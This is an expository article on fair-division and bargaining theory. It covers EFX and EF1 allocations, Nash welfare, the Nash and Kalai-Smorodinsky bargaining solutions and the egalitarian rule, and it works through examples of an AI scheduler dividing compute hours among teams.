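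Spliddit, a fair-division website where users spread 1,000 points over the goods they want to share, has used the rule since 2016. A user dividing inherited furniture with his three brothers had tested the site's earlier method on three people and five equally valued goods, and asked why it gave one person three goods and the others one each. Maximising the product instead gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

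The allocation that maximizes the product of the teams' values isn't always EFX. Suppose three machines are worth 20, 10 and 1 to team A, and 20, 1 and 10 to team B. The product is largest, at 300, when one team gets the first machine and each team gets the machine it values at 10. The team without the first machine would still envy the other team if the other team had only the first machine, so EFX fails. To satisfy EFX, the team without the first machine has to get both of the others, including the one it values at only 1, and the product falls to 220.

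### Computing the maximum

Maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard even for two parties with identical values, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The product of the values of the two shares is largest when the shares are as nearly equal as possible. A fast method would therefore also quickly determine whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum, which is a standard hard problem.

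Lee (2015) proved in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* that getting arbitrarily close to the maximum is hard too. According to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 93.5 per cent of the maximum, with Nash welfare measured as the geometric mean of the utilities. The Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximation, implies a lower threshold of 92.9 per cent. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the lower figure no longer depends on an assumption. The best fast algorithms guarantee about 69 per cent. The discoverer of a recent improvement on that figure estimated its size at 10⁻⁸⁰.

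These are worst cases, and real ones have been much easier. Caragiannis and colleagues turned the problem into an integer program that solved each of 1,281 cases from Spliddit in under 3 seconds. Random cases with 50 parties and 150 goods took less than 30 seconds. One user had to divide about 1,400 inherited goods among ten siblings, and the program could solve a problem of that size in roughly 15 seconds. A scheduler with a few dozen teams could probably compute the exact maximum.

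An allocation that only approximately maximises the product may fail EF1, so a system that has to stop early can lose the guarantee. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) gives an algorithm based on market prices that finds an EF1 and Pareto efficient allocation without maximising the product. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the values are whole numbers of limited size.

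### Where EFX allocations exist

Caragiannis told Quanta Magazine that no other available standard is closer to fairness than EFX (*With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World*, 2026). Whether an EFX allocation always exists depends on the number of parties, the form of their values and whether the items are goods or burdens.

| Items | Values | Parties | Does EFX always exist? |
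|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Any in which more is never worse | 2 | Yes |
| Goods | Additive | 3 | Yes |
| Goods | Additive | 4 or more | Unknown |
| Goods | Submodular | 3 or more | No |
| Chores | Additive | 4 or more | No |

For two parties, a version of cut-and-choose produces an EFX allocation. One party divides the items into two piles, either of which it would accept under the EFX standard, and the other party picks one.

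Chaudhury and colleagues proved that a complete EFX allocation always exists for three parties with additive values. Earlier methods started from an EFX allocation of some of the items and added the rest without making anyone worse off. Chaudhury and colleagues found a case where this is impossible, because every complete EFX allocation is worse for someone than the partial one. Their method lets some parties lose value along the way, as long as one party chosen at the start never does. *EFX Allocations* (2022) later showed that only one of the three parties needs additive values.

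In April 2026, Akrami and colleagues showed that an EFX allocation does not always exist for three parties and eight goods. They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Their formula's variables recorded which of any two sets of goods each party prefers. The formula required that preferences be consistent, that more goods be better than fewer, and that every possible allocation violate EFX for someone. With seven goods, the solver proved in about 30 hours that no such preferences exist. With eight, it found some in about 20 hours, and a computer can check them in seconds. The construction extends to more than three parties if there are at least five more goods than parties.

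The April counterexample allowed very general preferences and listed each party's ranking of all 256 sets of goods, so it gave little insight into why EFX fails. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives one that a person can check by hand, also with three parties and eight goods. The goods are three matching pairs and two single items. A set of four or more goods is worth only as much as the best three in it. The three parties have the same preferences, except that the pairs swap roles from one party to the next. This symmetry reduces the proof to three cases: one party gets at most one good, the shares have sizes 2, 2 and 4, or the shares have sizes 2, 3 and 3.

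The values in this example are submodular, meaning that an item adds less to a larger share than to a smaller one. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026) report in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* that a later version of the work by Akrami and colleagues also gives a submodular counterexample. Submodular values are common. For example, if an AI system divides data sets among research teams, a data set is worth less to a team that already has others that overlap with it.

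It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists for four or more parties with additive values. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, October 2026) calls the problem open, and Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists it as unsolved. The survey by Alkassar and colleagues, dated 30 November, contains neither a proof nor a counterexample, but it lists special cases where such an allocation always exists. These include four parties with at most nine goods, and any number of parties with no more than three different sets of values among them.

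As a fallback, n parties can always achieve EFX by leaving at most n − 2 goods unallocated, even with general preferences, so three parties would leave out at most one. With additive values, there is always a complete allocation that gives each party at least 61.8 per cent of what EFX requires.

### Chores

AI systems often assign burdens, such as night shifts or a backlog of bug reports. An allocation of such chores is EFX if nobody would envy anyone else after dropping one of their own chores, whichever one they drop.

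He and Tao (2026) proved in *EFX for Additive Chores* that for every number of parties from four upwards, some set of additive chores has no EFX allocation. Their counterexamples use only three types of chores and two types of parties. An EFX allocation always exists if the parties agree on how burdensome each chore is, or if there are only two types of chores. Epoch AI treats the counterexamples as some evidence that EFX allocations can also fail to exist for additive goods.

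### Fairness against efficiency

Even where an EFX allocation exists, it may waste value. Researchers already knew this could happen when some items are worthless to some parties. Mahabadi and colleagues showed in October 2026 that it can also happen when everyone values everything. Their example has four parties and eight goods:

| Good | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 | Value to party 3 | Value to party 4 |
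|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| y | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| p | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two large goods, x and y, cause the conflict. In any EFX allocation, each must be somebody's entire share. If a party had a large good and anything else, the others would each need a share worth at least as much to them as the large good alone, and the remaining goods aren't worth enough for that.

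One EFX allocation gives x to party 1, y to party 2, c, d and p to party 3, and a, b and q to party 4. Their values are 7, 7, 8 and 6. If party 2 instead gets b, c and q, party 3 gets y and p, and party 4 gets a and d, the values become 7, 8, 8 and 6, so party 2 gains and nobody loses. But the new allocation is not EFX, because party 4 values y alone at 7 and would envy party 3 even if p were removed from party 3's bundle. Every EFX allocation in the example has some improvement of this kind.

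Relaxing EFX slightly doesn't remove its conflict with Pareto efficiency. An allocation is α-EFX if every party values its own share at least α times as much as any other party's share with any one item removed. For every α above 2/3, Mahabadi and colleagues give an example with nine goods in which no α-EFX allocation is Pareto efficient. It is unknown whether some smaller α is always compatible with efficiency.

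When goods have additive values, maximising Nash welfare achieves both EF1 and efficiency. With other kinds of values, the two can conflict. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, constructed an example with two parties, eight goods and submodular values in which every EF1 allocation could be improved for both parties. Some goods in that example add no value to certain shares, but Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, found a similar example in which every extra good adds value. Teh also proved that, under this condition, two parties dividing seven or fewer goods always have an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient.

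### Promising "no serious envy"

An operator might want to promise that its AI scheduler will cause no serious envy. If that means EF1, the operator can keep the promise when dividing machines or other goods among any number of teams. If the teams' values are additive, it can promise efficiency as well. But a team that gets one poor machine while another gets the best machine and an equally poor one may still consider its envy serious.

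If the promise means EFX, the scheduler can keep it for two teams, and for three if their values are additive. For four or more, the operator can't honestly promise EFX in advance for every case, and for chores that promise would be false. The scheduler can still search for an EFX allocation in each case and report whether it found one. Eight machines can be divided among four teams in 65,536 ways. Twenty machines can be divided among them in about a trillion ways, so the search would need a better method than trying them all.

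Both versions assume that the scheduler knows all the items before it assigns any. *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (Cohen, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies items that arrive one at a time, must be assigned immediately and take up part of each recipient's limited capacity. Without further assumptions, no deterministic method can guarantee any fixed approximation to envy-freeness, even when each party compares its share only with as much of another's share as it would have room for. Guarantees become possible if the items don't differ too much in value per unit of capacity.

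The promise also has to specify the period it covers. If the scheduler maximises Nash welfare separately each week in the first machine example, A gets machine 1 every time, and each week's allocation is EFX. After four weeks, B values the machines it has had at 16 and A's at 24. Removing one machine for one week from A's share still leaves 18, so the four weeks together are not even EF1.

Planning two weeks at once makes an envy-free allocation possible. A can have machine 1 for one week and machine 2 for both, while B has machine 1 for the other week and machine 3 for both. A values its share at 11, B values its share at 10, and neither prefers the other's. Maximising Nash welfare over the two weeks would still give A machine 1 in both, because the product of the two values would be 14 × 8 = 112, compared with 11 × 10 = 110 for the envy-free allocation.

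## The Nash bargaining solution

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product of utilities limits envy when items cannot be divided. John Nash had proposed a very similar rule decades earlier to determine how much two parties should gain from an agreement, using only how much each values the possible outcomes.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, such as an employer and a union leader. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. A bargaining problem then consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. If A and B get utilities d_A and d_B without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair of utilities (a, b) that maximises

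(a − d_A) × (b − d_B),

among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement.

### The product and the sum

Both teams in the compute example get zero without an agreement, so their gains equal their utilities, x for A and √(1 − x) for B. The product x√(1 − x) is largest where its square, x²(1 − x), is largest. The derivative of the square, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3, so A gets 60 hours and B gets 30.

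The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, x + √(1 − x), and favours A more. The sum rises as long as another hour adds more to A's utility than it takes from B's. The gain equals the loss when 1 = 1/(2√(1 − x)), which gives x = 3/4, or 67.5 hours for A.

| Hours to A | Hours to B | A's utility | B's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 1.244 |
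| 67.5 | 22.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1.250 |

The product of the utilities is highest when moving a little more time to A would raise A's utility by the same percentage as it lowers B's. Maximizing the sum means equalizing the absolute changes instead. At 45 hours each, moving an hour to A raises A's utility by about 2.2 per cent and lowers B's by about 1.1 per cent, so the product rises. At 60 hours for A and 30 for B, the same move would raise A's utility and lower B's by about 1.7 per cent each, so the product no longer rises.

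Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine small objects and no money. In the trade that maximizes the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18. But the product would fall from 60 to 56, because Jack's gain would shrink by a fifth while Bill's would grow by only a sixth.

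### Four axioms

Nash didn't start from the product. He listed conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets all of them:

1. *Efficiency.* The solution is Pareto efficient.
2. *Symmetry.* If swapping the two parties would leave the bargaining problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. *Independence of utility scale.* Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement is the solution.
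4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Suppose a new policy limits A to 65 hours. The split of 60 and 30 is still possible, so the fourth axiom requires the scheduler to keep it. Nash argued that if two people would agree on a bargain, they should also be willing to agree beforehand not to consider certain others. This axiom is the most disputed, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced it to create a rival rule.

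The proof compares the feasible set with a simpler one that contains it.

1. Set the disagreement point at zero, and rescale the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). The third axiom permits this. In the compute example, it means multiplying A's utility by 3/2 and B's by √3.
2. No feasible pair of utilities now adds up to more than 2. Suppose one did. The parties can agree on lotteries, so every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to that pair is feasible too. A short step along the line changes the utilities to 1 + s and 1 + t, where s + t is above zero. The product becomes 1 + s + t + st. If the step is short enough, st is too small to matter and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum.
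3. Draw a square around the whole feasible set, symmetric between the parties, with one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is its solution as well.

The second step also implies that each party gets at least half of the largest gain it could have without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. In the rescaled units, each party gets 1 and could get at most 2 under that condition. In the compute example, A gets 67 per cent of its largest possible gain and B gets 58 per cent. With n parties, the same argument guarantees each at least 1/n of its largest possible gain.

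### No comparison between the parties

Because of the third axiom, the scheduler never has to decide how to weigh one team's satisfaction against the other's. If A reports its utility as 10x instead of x, every product is ten times as large and the best split is still 60 and 30 hours. The utilitarian rule would then give A all but about 14 minutes of the 90 hours.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. On one view they have no concrete meaning, and on the other they measure something, such as willingness to pay. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions assume the first view, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules assume the second.

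Even so, the Nash bargaining solution is related to the two rules that compare utilities, the utilitarian and the egalitarian. In the rescaled units of the proof, it equalizes the parties' utilities and maximizes their sum. In a 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch credits Lloyd Shapley with showing in 1969 that no other scale-independent rule can always do both under some scaling. It follows that with two parties, the Nash split lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian splits. In the compute example, A gets 67.5 hours under the utilitarian rule, 60 under Nash's and about 55.6 under the egalitarian rule.

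With three parties, the Nash bargaining solution can give one of them more than either the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule would. In an example adapted from Rachmilevitch's paper, an hour is always worth 10 to Alice, 5 to Bob and 1 to Carol. The utilitarian rule gives Alice every hour. The egalitarian rule equalises their benefits, so it gives Carol most of the hours and Bob about 15 per cent. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them a third, so Bob does better than under either of the other rules.

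### Diminishing returns and need

B gets only 30 hours because its utility flattens early. If B valued every hour equally, as A does, each team would get 45. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the same pair of utilities to model a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The survey also reports a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a party's Nash payoff rises when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

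This makes sense in a real negotiation, where a cautious party will accept a worse deal to avoid a breakdown, but it is harder to justify when a scheduler imposes the split and no talks can break down. B's curve may also have nothing to do with caution, since a utility function has the same shape whether a team dislikes gambling or learns most from its first few experiments.

As with envy-freeness, need has no effect on the result. If B's project became urgent and every hour became worth ten times as much to B, B would still get 30 hours.

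The reasons behind a utility function don't affect the Nash solution. B's first hours might be so valuable because they let a hospital check a drug for side effects, or because B's researchers enjoy new experiments and soon get bored. If the utilities are the same, so is the split. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this feature, called welfarism, which all the main bargaining rules share. Unlike the Nash solution, however, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules respond when someone's stakes rise tenfold.

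Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, list differences between people that might justify unequal shares, including needs, tastes, beliefs and effort. They propose testing rules such as Nash's against people's ethical judgements and rejecting any rule whose results differ significantly from those judgements. If people think that needs justify a larger share but tastes don't, a rule that uses only utilities will sometimes fail this test.

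### A defence of the product, and a reply

The practical defence of Nash's third axiom is that there is no agreed way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. A scheduler that compared the teams' satisfaction would need a common scale, and each team would want a scale that made its own stakes look larger.

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* offers a moral defence that also avoids the disputed fourth axiom. It relies on the Suppes-Sen principle, under which it doesn't matter who gets which utility. An outcome fails the principle if another feasible outcome would be better for both parties, possibly after they swap utilities. Mariotti shows that this principle leads to the Nash bargaining solution if the rule doesn't depend on scale.

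Suppose A's utility is multiplied by 1.1. The equal split of 45 hours each then gives A 0.55 and B 0.71, while the Nash split gives A 0.73 and B 0.58. Swapping the utilities in the Nash split would give A 0.58 and B 0.73, which is better for both than the equal split, so the principle rules out the equal split on this scale. A scale-independent rule must choose the same split on every scale, so it can never choose the equal one. Whenever one outcome has a larger product than another, the principle rules out the other on some scale, so the rule can choose only the outcome with the largest product.

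But swapping utilities between people makes moral sense only if their utilities are comparable. If they are, only the scale that measures satisfaction correctly matters, and a rule need not give the same answer on other scales. If they aren't, it is unclear why a comparison that works only after multiplying A's utility by 1.1 should count against the equal split.

INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* says it is not obvious whether to allow comparisons of utility between people. People constantly make rough comparisons in everyday life, for example when they let someone with an emergency go first. If two research teams have similar projects, ignoring the scale of their utilities is probably a sensible way to avoid an argument. If one project is medical and urgent and the other is routine, ignoring the scale means ignoring the most important difference between them.

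### Alternating offers

Nash's axioms don't describe how the parties bargain. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple procedure, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) likens to haggling in a bazaar. One party proposes a split. The other accepts it or, after a delay, makes a counter-offer, and they take turns until they agree. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1.

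Rubinstein ruled out threats that a party would not want to carry out. In the only equilibrium that remains, each party would offer just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and making its own proposal a round later, so the first offer succeeds. Suppose that A would propose a fraction x of the hours for itself, and B would propose a fraction y for A. Then

√(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y) and y = δx,

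which gives x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

| Discount factor per round | A's hours if A proposes first | A's hours if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| 0.9 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| 0.99 | 60.3 | 59.7 |

As the delay between offers shrinks, the discount factor approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears, and A's share approaches the Nash split of 60 hours. A's proposal gives the teams utilities of x and δ√(1 − y), and B's gives them δx and √(1 − y), so both proposals have the same product of utilities, δx√(1 − y). The Nash split has the largest product, so it lies between the two proposals, and they converge on it as they move closer together.

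If the parties don't mind waiting but each rejected offer carries a risk that the talks collapse, the outcome again approaches the Nash split as that risk shrinks.

When one party is more patient than the other, the limit shifts in the more patient party's favour. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the outcome then maximises a product in which each utility is raised to the power 1/r, where r is the rate at which delay reduces an agreement's value to that party. If B's r is half of A's, each team gets 45 hours, and if A's r is half of B's, A gets 72 hours.

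A party's patience may predict how much it gets from bargaining, but it is a poor reason for a scheduler to give a team more hours. A team with an urgent deadline is likely to be impatient, so its urgency would reduce its share. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be.

The prediction also depends on how delay affects the parties and on how many parties there are. If each round of delay reduces their payoffs by a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, the party that loses less per round gets all or nearly all of the gain. Avner Shaked found that with three parties, any division can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least one half. Alternating offers therefore support the Nash product for two principals, but only with further assumptions for more than two.

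### Unequal weights

A scheduler's designers may want to favour one party for reasons other than patience. The weighted Nash product does this by maximising

(a − d_A)^p × (b − d_B)^(1 − p),

where p is A's weight, between 0 and 1. According to Kıbrıs, the rules of this form are the only ones that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

In the compute example, A's share of the hours is 2p/(1 + p). If A paid for two-thirds of the cluster and the scheduler therefore sets p at 2/3, A gets 72 hours, or 80 per cent of the total. Equal weights already give A two-thirds of the hours, because the square root in B's utility function has the same effect on the product as halving B's weight. To give both teams 45 hours, the scheduler would have to give B twice A's weight.

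These weights have one advantage over the weights in a weighted sum because their effect doesn't depend on the units of utility. But someone still has to choose them and defend the choice.

### Computing the solution

The Nash bargaining solution is usually easy to compute when the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(a − d_A) + log(b − d_B), which has a single peak on a convex set. Software can therefore start at any split that gives everyone a gain and keep improving it without getting stuck at a lower peak. This holds for any number of parties.

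The best-known version for divisible goods with additive values is the Eisenberg-Gale programme, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959. Let vᵢⱼ be party i's value for the whole of good j, let xᵢⱼ be the fraction of that good it receives, and let wᵢ be its weight. The programme is to

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ log(Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ), with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j and every xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Standard methods solve this programme in polynomial time. The solution also yields a price for each good, equal to the rate at which the maximum would rise with the supply of that good. At these prices, each party's share is the best it could buy with a budget of wᵢ. With equal weights, the programme therefore finds the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, as in the earlier market for day and night hours.

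### When the feasible set is not convex

Nash made the feasible set convex by allowing lotteries, so a fair bargain could be a coin toss to decide who benefits. People may refuse to settle some joint decisions by chance, and the feasible set may then consist of a few separate points.

Suppose a company has to choose one of three policies, which give two principals utilities of (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.25, so maximising the product leaves a tie between the first two policies and rejects the third, which is a compromise. Nash's axioms, however, favour the compromise, because the problem is symmetric and only the compromise gives both principals the same utility. Without convexity, maximising the product no longer follows from the axioms. If the principals accept a coin toss between the first two policies, each has an expected utility of 0.6, and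 the product rises to 0.36.

The Nash solution can also become harder to compute, as it does when items are indivisible. A search that makes small improvements may stop at a local maximum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere.

### A neural network that proposes Nash splits

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a neural network to propose Nash splits for two parties. Its inputs are each party's disagreement utility, budget and a weight for that party's priorities. The network is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a pair of utilities. In the last steps, a correction pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from outcomes that are worse than disagreement for either party, and keeps it inside an assumed feasible set.

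The tests used artificial bargaining problems and two collections of negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in Deal or No Deal, the parties divide books, hats and balls. The scores below are the average product of the parties' gains as a percentage of the average maximum product.

| Data | Standard network trained to imitate the data | Diffusion model without the correction | Diffusion model with the correction |
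|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | 40.10 | 24.29 | 99.45 |
| CaSiNo | 0.03 | 5.64 | 54.24 |
| Deal or No Deal | 61.83 | 67.47 | 88.67 |

With the correction, every proposal left both parties at least as well off as they would have been without an agreement. The timing of the correction greatly affected the score on the artificial problems, which fell to 59.29 per cent when the correction was applied at every step.

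Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores on CaSiNo to the training data, because people often accept deals that leave gains unclaimed, and a network trained to imitate them does the same. This suggests that designers who want an AI system to maximise the Nash product should make that an explicit objective.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because Singh and colleagues tuned the correction's settings on the test data. The correction also assumes that the feasible set is a quarter disc of radius 1. If that boundary and the disagreement point are known, an ordinary optimiser can find the best pair of utilities directly. The network outputs only a pair of utilities, so someone still has to work out which division of the items, if any, would produce them. A scheduler that already knows the teams' utilities and the available hours would do better to maximise the Nash product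 directly.

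## The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the choice among rules

Under the Nash bargaining solution, a party can end up with less when new options appear, even if those options raise the most it could get for any given amount the other party receives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) objected to this in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* and proposed a different rule.

Suppose Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 without an agreement. An agreement can give either of them 1 and the other 0, or give both 0.75. They can also agree on lotteries between these outcomes. Then a new agreement becomes available that gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.7.

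| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of the feasible set | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) |
| Most Bob can get if Alice gets 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Most Bob can get if Alice gets 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Nash bargaining solution | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

For any positive payoff to Alice, Bob can now get more than before. But the new agreement has the largest product of payoffs, so the Nash solution moves to it and Bob's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both payoffs to about 0.77, through a lottery that selects the new agreement 77 per cent of the time and otherwise gives Bob everything.

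Bob has a reasonable complaint against the Nash solution, since he loses from a change that only added opportunities. Alice can reply that the new agreement gives her the most she could get and leaves Bob only slightly worse off. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she gives up 0.23 so that Bob can have an extra 0.07.

### Equal fractions of the ideal

The rule starts from each party's ideal utility, the most it could get without leaving anyone else worse off than at the disagreement point. Together these utilities form the ideal point, which is usually not feasible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. If m_A and m_B are the ideal utilities, then

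(a − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (b − d_B) / (m_B − d_B),

so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Howard Raiffa had suggested the same rule in 1953 as a guide for an impartial arbiter, which is close to the position of an AI scheduler.

In the compute example, both ideal utilities are 1 and the disagreement point is zero, so the rule sets x = √(1 − x). The solution is x ≈ 0.618, which gives A 55.6 hours and B 34.4. Each team gets 62 per cent of its maximum utility, whereas the Nash split gives A 67 per cent and B 58. B still gets fewer hours than A because of its diminishing returns, but the gap is smaller than under Nash's rule.

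Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and independence of utility scale. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that a party not get less when new options appear and the most the other party could get stays the same. In the example with Alice and Bob, the most Alice could get is 1 both before and after the new options appear, so Bob must not get less.

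Kıbrıs gives a short proof that only one two-party rule satisfies all four axioms:

1. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then some point (t, t).
2. Consider a smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (t, t). It is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require the rule to choose (t, t).
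3. Restore the missing options. The ideal point doesn't change, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than t. Since (t, t) is efficient in the full set, neither can get more without the other getting less, and the rule must still choose (t, t).

### Options that nobody would use

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on extreme outcomes that neither party expects to get. Suppose again that a new policy limits A to 65 hours. The Nash split of 60 and 30 doesn't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky split gave A 55.6 hours, already well within the limit, but A's share falls to 45.6 hours because the limit lowers A's ideal utility to 0.72.

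Whether this is a fault depends on what the rule is for. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that Nash's axiom is usually criticized because removing options can greatly shift bargaining power, and a rule that keeps its old answer does not reflect this. Nakamura adds that the criticism is no longer persuasive if an accepted measure already exists of how good each outcome is for the group. If a scheduler's designers had such a measure, they would have no reason to move ten hours because of a limit that A was never going to reach.

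Nakamura also studies a weaker axiom, which applies only when all parties have equal maximum utilities both before and after the options disappear. In that case, the rule must select the same outcome. A family of rules satisfies both this axiom and the standard ones, with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other.

The two extremes can differ greatly when lotteries are unavailable. Nash's product is higher at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) than at the compromise (0.5, 0.5). In such cases, Nakamura defines the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the outcome that makes the smallest fraction of a principal's maximum as large as possible. This rule selects the compromise, because it gives each principal 56 per cent of their maximum of 0.9, while each of the other policies leaves one principal with 33 per cent.

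### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail completely. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol get nothing unless they agree on one of two policies or on a lottery between them. One policy gives them utilities of (1, 0, 1), and the other gives (0, 1, 1).

Alice, Bob and Carol could each get at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires an outcome that gives them all the same utility. But Alice and Bob like different policies and Carol likes both, so her expected utility always equals the sum of theirs. The three utilities can be equal only at (0, 0, 0). The rule therefore selects that outcome, which is no better than having no agreement. The Nash solution is a coin toss between the policies, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).

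Roth discovered this failure (*An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, 1979). It is milder if Carol can throw away part of her benefit, because the rule then selects (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). That still wastes half of what Carol could have without taking anything from the others. The problem does not arise when three teams divide hours that all of them want, since the scheduler can always pass one team's surplus to the others. It is a risk in joint decisions, where one party's satisfaction often can't be transferred to another.

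The usual repair is to drop the demand for equal fractions and make the smallest fraction as large as possible, considering only efficient outcomes. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). If several outcomes have the same smallest fraction, the rule can then maximise the second smallest, then the third, and so on. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that axioms similar to Kalai and Smorodinsky's lead to a unique rule of this kind. One of these axioms restores a limited version of Nash's independence condition, which applies only when the ideal point stays the same.

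In *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) apply the repaired rule to engineering and machine learning problems by treating each competing objective as a party. With many objectives, there are too many efficient designs to list, and the rule selects one balanced design. They warn that taking the logarithm of an objective can change the result, since independence of utility scale doesn't cover logarithms.

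The repaired rule is not monotonic. Roth proved that for three or more parties, no rule can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity is required only when new options leave the ideal point unchanged.

To see why, suppose new options let Alice, Bob and Carol choose any utilities between 0 and 1 that total at most 2. An efficient and symmetric rule must now give each of them 2/3. Before the change, any efficient agreement gave Carol 1. She therefore loses a third of her utility, although the change only added options and the ideal point is still (1, 1, 1).

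*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) strengthens the result by dropping the symmetry requirement. Efficiency and monotonicity therefore conflict directly, and even a rule that favours one party can't avoid the conflict. In the same example, the original two policies both suit Carol, so monotonicity guarantees her a utility of 1 in the larger set. Starting from two policies that both suit Alice would guarantee Alice 1, and likewise for Bob. The rule would have to give all three a utility of 1, but their total cannot exceed 2.

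### The egalitarian rule

A rule that compares utilities between people can protect everyone from losing when options are added. The egalitarian rule gives all parties the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. In the compute example, it gives A 55.6 hours, the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because both teams' ideal utilities are 1. The two rules differ once A has a limit of 65 hours, because the egalitarian rule ignores ideal utilities and keeps the same split.

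This also shows that Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom allows a party to lose when options are added. Removing the limit only adds options, but it raises A's ideal utility, and B loses ten hours as a result. Under the egalitarian rule, no party ever loses from new options. Kalai proved in 1977 that it is the only symmetric rule that has this property, is unaffected by adding constants to utilities, and never selects an outcome if another would be better for everyone. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to games in which smaller groups can cooperate on their own. They found that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian rules are again the only monotonic ones.

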